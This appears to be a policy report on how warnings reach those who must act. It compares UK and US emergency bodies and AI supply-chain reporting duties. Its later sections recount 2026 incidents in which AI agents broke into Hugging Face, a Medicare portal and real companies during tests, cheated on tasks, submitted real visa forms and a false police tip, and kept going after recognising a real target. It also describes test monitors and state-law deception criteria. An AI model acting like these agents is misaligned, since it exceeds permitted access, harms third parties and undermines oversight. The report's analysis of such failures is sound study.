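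### Lead departments in Britain

Britain appoints one government department in advance to lead on each kind of civil emergency, and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates the other departments. The health department was in charge of preparing for a pandemic. It had the medical expertise, but it did not control schools, borders or support for businesses, and it could not order other departments to get ready.

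In 2016 the UK government tested its plans for an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The National Audit Office, which audits the government, later found that officials had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons by June 2020. They had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The lead department knew what it needed to do, but nobody made sure that it or the other departments finished the work.

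Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, published her first report in July 2024. She found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza, and that responsibility was spread across far too many organisations. She recommended ending the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country and giving the Cabinet Office the lead. She also called for an independent body, set up by law, to advise the government and assess how well prepared it was.

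The government replied in January 2025. It agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office's role but kept lead departments, and it did not commit to creating the independent body. There is a good case for keeping lead departments, since a health department knows more about disease and already works with hospitals. But the model needs someone above the departments who can settle disputes between them and check unfinished work.

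In autumn 2025 the government held another large pandemic exercise, called Pegasus. Judging by Cygnus, such an exercise is useful only if somebody has the job of making sure its lessons are acted on, perhaps for years.

### The White House pandemic office

In 2018 the first Trump administration broke up a National Security Council team that dealt with global health threats and moved its staff to other teams. After the pandemic, Congress tried to create a more permanent body, and in December 2022 it passed a law setting up the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The office opened the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general and military doctor.

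The pandemic office had direct access to the president's staff and could bring agencies together, but it could not command them. Its first serious test was bird flu, which scientists found in American dairy cattle in March 2024. The Agriculture Department dealt with the cattle, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with infected people, and the Food and Drug Administration with milk. The office could not make a farm test its workers or its herd. Critics thought testing was too slow, although it is hard to say how much a stronger office would have sped it up.

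The office lost almost all its staff after a new president took office in 2025, according to press reports that summer. Congress had written the office into law, but the law did not require the president to staff it with experts or follow their advice.

### Disasters that did not happen

All these bodies are hard to judge because nobody can point to a disaster they prevented. The public hears about the bomber who got onto a plane but may never learn about one who was arrested early, especially if the evidence is secret. The Congressional Research Service observed that the counterterrorism centre's successes often "go unreported while the failures are trumpeted". A list of known cases will therefore make almost any agency look worse than it is.

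A long period without a major attack does not show whether appointing an owner worked, either. WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) noted that the United States had suffered nothing comparable to the attacks of 11 September in the 25 years since. It quoted Steven Cash, a former intelligence official, who thought the agencies had made important advances in sharing information. But the country also fought al-Qaeda abroad, strengthened cockpit doors and spent far more on security, and any of these might explain the absence of such attacks.

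Chance could also explain the absence of an attack. Suppose that, without any reform, attacks on that scale would happen at random about once every 25 years. The chance of none in a given 25-year period would still be 37 per cent. If the reforms halved the risk, that chance would rise to only 61 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore only weak evidence that the reforms worked.

The drawbacks of prevention are much easier to see than its benefits. A developer can count the weeks that the Building Safety Regulator delayed a project, but nobody can name the people who would have died in a building it refused to approve. This helps critics and makes it tempting to cut the staff who prevent disasters. But agencies can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that every year without a disaster proves their value.

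Near misses are better evidence of how well agencies work than a lack of deaths. Abdulmutallab killed no one because his bomb failed, but he had got past every check. Investigators can also ask how long a body took to respond to a warning and whether it finished the tasks it set itself after an exercise. An outside reviewer with access to secret files could check a sample of the plots an agency claims to have stopped. These methods can show whether a body is working or idle, though not exactly how many lives it has saved.

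### How the owners compare

The table rates each body's powers and practice against the test of ownership. The ratings are rough judgments, and those for the White House pandemic office cover the period when it had staff.

| Body | Can draw information from others | Can assign tasks | Follows them up | Can raise obstacles | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
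| National Counterterrorism Center | Yes | In plans only | Partly | Yes | Disputed in 2010 |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Yes | Partly, through designation | Partly | Yes | Partly, as a group |
| Financial Policy Committee | Yes | Yes, in set areas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building Safety Regulator | Yes, for high-rise buildings | Yes, to builders and owners | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| UK health department, for pandemics | Partly | No | Poorly | Yes | Partly |
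| White House pandemic office | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Weakly |

Almost all of these bodies could take a problem to someone more powerful. That was the easiest condition to meet, because it required very little of other agencies. Far fewer could give binding instructions. The Financial Policy Committee could, and it probably has the best record. It had a defined field, the Bank of England's large staff to draw on, and members who had to explain their decisions in public. In 2020 it could act without first persuading a dozen agencies.

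The comparison covers too few cases to prove that these features caused the better results. The committee has not faced a banking crisis like that of 2008, and the pandemic overwhelmed governments that had organised themselves in very different ways. The committee's work may also be easier to supervise than counterterrorism, because banks have to report their capital. Legislators may find it easier to grant strong powers where they can measure the danger.

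Strong powers are also not enough on their own. The Federal Reserve had authority over Silicon Valley Bank and knew about many of its problems, but it acted too slowly. The Building Safety Regulator's staff could not keep up with the decisions that only it could make. A government that gives one body the power to stop dangerous work also has to pay for enough experts to avoid delaying safe work.

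## Who in the AI industry sees a danger, and whom must they tell?

Several organisations are usually involved in a frontier AI system. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds the model. A cloud provider rents out the computers and often sells access to the model. A deployer puts the model to use, for example as an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Outside evaluators test models, and hosting sites distribute the ones that developers publish openly. Any of these organisations, or an ordinary user, may be the first to notice a danger.

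The table describes the usual situation, although contracts vary and a company such as Google fills several of these roles.

| Role | Can see | Cannot see | Must tell | Reasons to stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, its own tests, logs of requests it handles | What an agent did inside a customer's systems | In the EU, companies that build on its model; some governments after serious incidents | Lawsuits, rivals, customers' privacy |
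| Cloud provider | Traffic, computing load, accounts | The purpose of a customer's task | Its customer, if their contract says so | Promises not to inspect customers' data |
| Deployer | The task, the agent's permissions, records of its own systems | The model's training, other customers' problems | Its supplier, if a contract or law requires it | Liability, embarrassment, lack of time |
| Evaluator | Behaviour in tests, sometimes of unreleased models | Behaviour in everyday use | The developer, by contract | Confidentiality terms, fear of losing access |
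| Host of open models | Files, downloads, complaints | What people do with their copies | Usually nobody, about a model's misbehaviour | Too many models to check |
| User | The answer or the damage | Often, which model caused it | Usually nobody | Not knowing where to report it |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that NIST, the American standards agency, held in 2025 for about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant wanted to know when to report things "up vs down" the chain of suppliers. Another did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The paper also cites an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team without access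 failed, and most deployers don't have access either.

Privacy rules keep some of this information apart on purpose. Amazon, for example, has told customers of its Bedrock cloud service that the models' developers cannot see their prompts. This protects patients' records and trade secrets, but a developer may never see the request that led to an accident. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

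### A borrowed password

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to compare suppliers' prices. One night a supplier's website refuses to show its price list. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, logs in to the supplier's staff pages and copies the list. Four organisations have some evidence of the problem, and each has a harmless explanation for it:

| Organisation | Evidence | Harmless explanation |
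|---|---|---|
| Freight company | The agent logged in with a password nobody had given it | Somebody set its permissions badly |
| Cloud provider | A burst of traffic to one website at night | The customer was busy |
| Developer | The model asked to open a file and fill in a web form | These are ordinary steps in an ordinary task |
| Evaluator | An earlier version of the model used passwords it found during a test | The test was artificial |

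The freight company changes the password and closes the case. The evaluator told the developer about its test months ago, but its confidentiality agreement stops it from telling anyone else. None of them knows that the model tends to use other people's passwords when it gets stuck, and that thousands of other companies use a version that still does this.

A hypothetical example shows how much they lose by not sharing what they know. Suppose an expert would have put the chance that the released model had this tendency at only 1 per cent, and that the evaluator's result and the freight company's login record are each ten times as likely if the model has the tendency as if it doesn't. Either one alone raises the chance to about 9 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. Together they raise it to about 50 per cent. This treats the two as independent evidence, which is reasonable because they came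 from different settings. The cloud provider's and developer's records describe the same night as the login record, so they would mostly add detail.

The developer comes closest to having the whole warning because it has both the evaluator's report and its own logs. But a request to open a file looks the same in the logs whether or not the agent was allowed to open it, and the staff who read evaluators' reports may never see customers' complaints. A phone call from the freight company might be enough to fill the gap. The company has little reason to call, because it would have to admit that its agent broke into a supplier's website, and most of the benefit would go to the developer's other customers.

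The supplier might also notice the login, but it has no contract with the developer and may not know that an AI system was involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, disclosed a break-in by an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

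The model's training may have encouraged the agent to use the password, or a web page may have contained hidden instructions to log in. To find out why the agent used it, an investigator would need records from several of these companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It recommends that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Even a developer with all the records may struggle to identify the cause. In April 2025, an update caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

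### What contracts leave out

On 14 May 2026 NIST held another workshop, on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, they discussed how model developers, cloud providers, resellers and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of fixing a problem. A customer may therefore be unable to investigate its own agent. Participants wanted contracts to require vendors to notify customers of incidents, allow audits and preserve evidence. Preserving evidence is especially important because an AI system may behave differently the next time, so investigators often cannot reproduce the incident.

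Keeping better records would create a privacy problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans new guidance but has set no deadlines.

These findings are the opinions of people who deal with such incidents, and the workshop did not measure how many contracts lack the clauses. But lawyers have described similar problems. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model without giving its customer adequate notice. It also notes that an agent can make an unauthorised transaction without causing a reportable data breach. A contract that requires notice only of data breaches would not require notice in the freight company's case.

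### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that these developers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Those companies can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if they think a developer has broken these rules.

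Developers must also document their tests and the results, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, they give this documentation to the EU's AI Office only when the office asks for it. Whoever built the freight company's agent might therefore hear about the password problem only if the model's developer considered it a limitation.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs. If another company turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose "known limitations and failure modes", according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Deployers that identify a serious incident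 must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Once in force, the rules would probably still not help in the freight company's case, because comparing prices is not normally a high-risk use.

The written agreements may also be hard to make. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes agents that combine several models and consult outside websites as they work. A provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it does not know about, and a website's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using the site. Providers that access a model over the internet typically cannot see the supplier's logs. The provider must investigate after a serious incident, but the Act's article on incident reporting does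 not oblige its suppliers to help. Any duty to help would have to come from the rules on written agreements.

Schnurr recommends that each company get information from its direct suppliers, who would get it from theirs. He also recommends that suppliers volunteer some information, such as news of an update, because a customer cannot ask about a change it does not know about. Going through direct suppliers is more practical than asking one company to find and question everyone in the chain. But at each handover, somebody may decide that a warning is unimportant. If each company passes on nine important warnings out of ten, about two-thirds will get through four handovers.

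Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so that rules for risky uses do not spread to every digital service. That aim is reasonable, but the limit would leave some of the companies furthest from the user with no clear duty to warn anyone. Schnurr wrote for a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave the project support or input but are not responsible for his conclusions.

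### Sharing between developers

AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about some of the most serious dangers, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

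The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but its account gives no figures or cases that would let outsiders judge this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found the agreement's practical details unclear. Some secrecy is justified because describing a weakness could help an attacker.

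The Frontier Model Forum at most partly meets the test of ownership. It gives competitors a legal way to share information, but its account describes no power to demand information from them or assign them tasks. The deployers and evaluators in the freight company's case would not be part of the pilot unless they worked for a member firm. In its slides for NIST's May workshop, the Forum also says it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

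The Forum acknowledges that companies may not share information because they fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits or losing an advantage to competitors. It also warns that information may not reach the people who need it if nobody has the job of receiving it or acting on it. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, because too many compulsory reports could hide the serious ones. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the danger is real. Voluntary sharing, however, lets companies keep quiet about near misses that embarrass them, and these may be the most informative.

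### Engineers and outside researchers

Some people who build parts of AI systems do not think warning about harm is their job. In 2023 David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. The engineers often thought questions about harm were beyond their power, ability or responsibility, and some left them to the next or previous person in the chain. Programmers are used to making components that others can use without knowing how they work, which is usually efficient. The study is too small to show how common this attitude is, and it predates today's agents. But the engineers' answers resemble what many witnesses said about the cladding at Grenfell.

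Researchers with no contract with a developer can avoid the confidentiality terms that bind evaluators. But if they get round a model's safeguards to test them, they may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and could lose their accounts or face legal action. The same method may also work on other developers' models, so telling one company is not enough. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI lagged far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders.

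Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending each report to every company it might concern. With that system, researchers would not have to work out whom to tell, though each company would still have to act on the report. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still cited Longpre's point that there was no central body to receive such reports.

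### Models with no operator to notify

A developer can correct or switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some people run these models on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the site hosting the weights can see what happens. The developer can publish a safer version and the host can delete the original, but neither can correct, switch off or recall copies already downloaded.

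*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next, and that the worm changed its strategy as it spread. If criminals released a similar worm, the people running the model would be the attackers, so warning them would be pointless. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy AI, because developers cannot observe incidents with open models. This would help when a business runs the model and is willing to report a problem.

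Open models also make it easier to raise an alarm, because researchers can test their own copies without fear of losing access and generally do not need a developer's permission to publish what they find. When nobody can find or stop the person running a dangerous copy, it is often most useful to warn its possible victims, who may be able to fix the weaknesses in their own computers before an attack.

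## What happened to the warnings in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, several developers found that their AI agents had broken into or misused real computer systems during tests or training. In most cases the developer took weeks or months to notice, and the systems' owners learned of it only when the developer told them. The table gives the main dates, with a dash where a date is unknown.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | First to notice |
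|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI model in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | 23 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in three companies, during tests by the firm Irregular | From April | 24 July | 27 July (Anthropic reached two of the three) | 30 July | Anthropic |
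| Anthropic model in a fourth organisation | January | August | — | 9 September | Apparently Anthropic |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October, to the State Department | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to Philadelphia police | 9 October | Anthropic |

### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of their safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. Arnold and Llerena recount that Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its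 agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

The victim raised the alarm four days before the developer, OpenAI, knew it was involved, although OpenAI had plenty of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

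Hugging Face's announcement also led to the discovery of other cases. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later, on 23 July. OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and tests, and found the Australian intrusion in August. Models had been entering other organisations' systems since January without either developer noticing. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in or kept quiet about it, both reviews might have started much later.

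### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published figures, but it gained non-public access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the system, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

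The model entered the portal on 18 June. Stone (2026) calculated in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI noticed 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. OpenAI sent the notice on 10 September to a general public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

OpenAI had better contacts available. According to Stone, it had roughly 75 staff in Australia and had retained a lobbying firm since July. Released emails show OpenAI's representatives coordinating announcements with ministers' offices and offering to talk by phone. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the notice arrived. Marles did not know how much Altman had known at the time.

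OpenAI said it had waited so that it could investigate and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The company had some reason for caution, since early findings can be wrong. But the model had copied credentials, and Services Australia could have changed them in August if it had known.

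Smalley and Greig say that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly revealed the intrusion on Wednesday, 23 September, but The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* gives the date as 24 September. The difference is probably due to time zones, because Albanese was in New York.

OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian government websites. OpenAI judged that one of these cases, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the model's access seemed consistent with what the public could see. The company may well be right, but it was applying its own criterion to evidence that outsiders did not have.

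On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. They had taken publicly available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). An attempt to break into the Department of Education's website had failed.

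### Who should have noticed in the Irregular tests?

Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, set up fictional companies for Anthropic's models to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, models entered the systems of three real organisations.

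Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests were connected to the internet. Irregular provided the test environment and was well placed to check its connections. Anthropic had records of what its models did and why. In four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that a system belonged to a real company, but continued anyway. Anyone who read those records carefully would probably have seen the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly and monitored the tests as they ran.

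The affected companies could have noticed an intruder, but they could not have known it came from a safety test. The two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In one of the attacks, a model published malicious software on a public site where programmers share code. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers. The software looked like ordinary malware, and Anthropic learned what had happened only from its own review.

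Noticing was therefore the job of both the developer and the evaluator, and each could leave it to the other. Once Anthropic knew, it was clearly responsible for telling the companies. It contacted them and Irregular on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a sensible way to get them done, but it did not settle whether the developer or the evaluator should have been watching.

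An evaluator can also raise the alarm itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's first review missed a batch of records. According to SecurityWeek, the company found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they revealed a fourth intrusion that had occurred in January. By then the company had searched far more widely, judging by the title of The Next Web's article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The article treats the four cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models.

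Other developers had similar trouble. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside lab was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. This delay does not show how long the three companies waited to be told, because Google may have notified them privately much earlier.

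### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic next discovered cases of misuse of public websites. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but sometimes submitted the real one. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model sent the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

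On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model sent the police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data but had not ruled out submitting forms.

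An AI model submitted a false homicide tip, which was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described these and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The White House called the use of government systems "unauthorised and fraudulent". Anthropic is probably right that the harm was minimal, but this was partly because of the spam filter and because the State Department had not processed the applications.

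Accounts differ on when Anthropic first told the federal government. A State Department official said the company contacted the department on Thursday, 8 October. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that Anthropic contacted the government's new AI task force on 9 October. The accounts could both be true, since they concern different offices. If so, the company told the city's police, the State Department and the task force on three successive days.

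### Late detection and late notice

The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip, which combines the delay in detecting it with the delay in reporting it. Hoefer (2026) similarly writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the case has at least three different clocks.

Most of the delay came before the companies noticed the incidents. The false tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. In the Irregular tests, the earliest intrusions went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic then took three days to contact the companies. Even in the Medicare case, which had the longest wait between detection and notice, detection took 54 of the 84 days.

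Developers have a partial defence, because they produce so many records. Altman has described having petabytes of logs to search, and Stone estimates that one petabyte would fill about 4,000 iPhones. But Anthropic identified the three Irregular incidents within a day of starting its review, so their late discovery had less to do with the difficulty of the search than with nobody having started one earlier. The January case supports the defence better, because Anthropic missed it even when it was looking.

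Uncertainty about whom to tell explains much less of the delay. OpenAI had chosen to finish investigating first, and did not blame its 30-day delay on the lack of a contact. But the general inbox may have slowed the response after 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays and worries in Canberra, based on emails and texts. Contact was a clearer problem for Anthropic in the Irregular case, where it was still trying to reach the third company when it published its report.

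A lack of rules may have indirectly delayed detection. A company has less reason to search old records for incidents if it has no clear legal duty to report them and no official is waiting to hear about them. No timeline can show how much difference this made.

### Earlier warnings inside the companies

Before any of these discoveries, and months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees reportedly said that the company was not monitoring its tests satisfactorily. According to Stone, The New York Times reported that the company ignored them. If this is accurate, the warning had an owner, because OpenAI ran the tests and could have improved the monitoring. The failure would then be closer to refusal or neglect than to diffuse responsibility.

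Months earlier, METR had also reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena note that people had sometimes dismissed examples of cheating as artificial or contrived. This was disbelief rather than diffuse responsibility, and the Hugging Face case made that disbelief much harder to sustain.

At Anthropic, warnings about defective training tasks did have an owner, but the company had too few people to deal with them properly and sometimes misjudged them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system for finding defects in the tasks it uses to train models, such as tasks that reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than its staff could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. Even afterwards, human reviewers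 sometimes dismissed the automated system's warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic suspects that such defects contributed to the break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks and put it through simulated versions of several incidents. The model attacked simulated companies, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic did not claim that they were the only cause.

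### How the companies explained themselves and what they changed

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response, and called the case "a new kind of cyber incident". The company has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, so models there see only stored copies of web pages. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and called staff to review it urgently, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

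OpenAI also promised an Australian task force that would include independent experts and focus on improving notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The task force would address the 30 days and the inbox, while the technical changes address the 54 days.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. On 30 July, it said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had wrongly told the models they were offline. It also stressed that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. By 31 August, Anthropic had accepted that the incidents also showed two problems with the models' behaviour. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been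 willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and some of its training while it added controls. An automated monitor now blocks a model that tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, and alerts a person. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms, and that it had generally checked only a sample of the evaluation records afterwards.

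It now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to keep tests off the internet by default, verify this before each evaluation and monitor every run. If a model goes beyond its permitted targets, the monitor should stop the test and alert someone at the testing firm. But the published practices do not specify who must then tell the company whose system the model has entered.

These first changes were aimed mainly at hacking. The model sent its 19 visa applications in August, while Anthropic was still making the changes, and a monitor that looks for escapes might not have flagged an ordinary web form. In October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

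## Which authority in the United States would have to act on a warning about frontier AI?

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model. The model finds previously unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and works out how to exploit them. During one test it also gets past its restrictions and spends an hour on the open internet before an engineer stops it. It damages nothing and hurts nobody, but the developer's managers agree that they have found a serious danger. At the end of 2026, several American authorities would have wanted to know about it, but it is doubtful whether the managers would have had to tell any of them.

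### When state law requires a report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

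All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
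3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody has suffered harm in the power-station case, so the managers would have to file a report only if the model had deceived them and the other conditions in the last item held.

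Arnold and Llerena applied those conditions to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions and tried to finish a test with stolen answers. This might count as deception, but the agents may just have used every means available, and in July nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The test was supposed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so it was arguably not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI may therefore have had no legal duty to report the attack.

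The power-station model would meet the condition about catastrophic risk more easily, since an attack on the electricity supply could kill many people. Deception would be harder to establish. The model probably deceived its developer if it switched off a log before it went online, but probably did not if it used a connection that an engineer had left open by mistake, even though the danger to power stations is the same in both cases.

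The law requires a report only if all three conditions hold, so small doubts about each can compound. If the developer's lawyer thinks each condition is 60 per cent likely to hold, and the conditions are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is only about 22 per cent. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether a model was deceptive, even though reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

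SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send California's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The managers might have to mention the dangerous ability in that summary even if they did not have to file an incident report. But three months is a long time when a model is already in use inside the company. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict states from sharing what they learn from such assessments, although states often lack the expertise to deal with national security threats themselves.

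The emergency office cannot order a developer to stop a test or postpone a release. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a company that reports on time has not violated the reporting rule. The report needs little more than the date and a short summary.

### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

Hoefer recounts that in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and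 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

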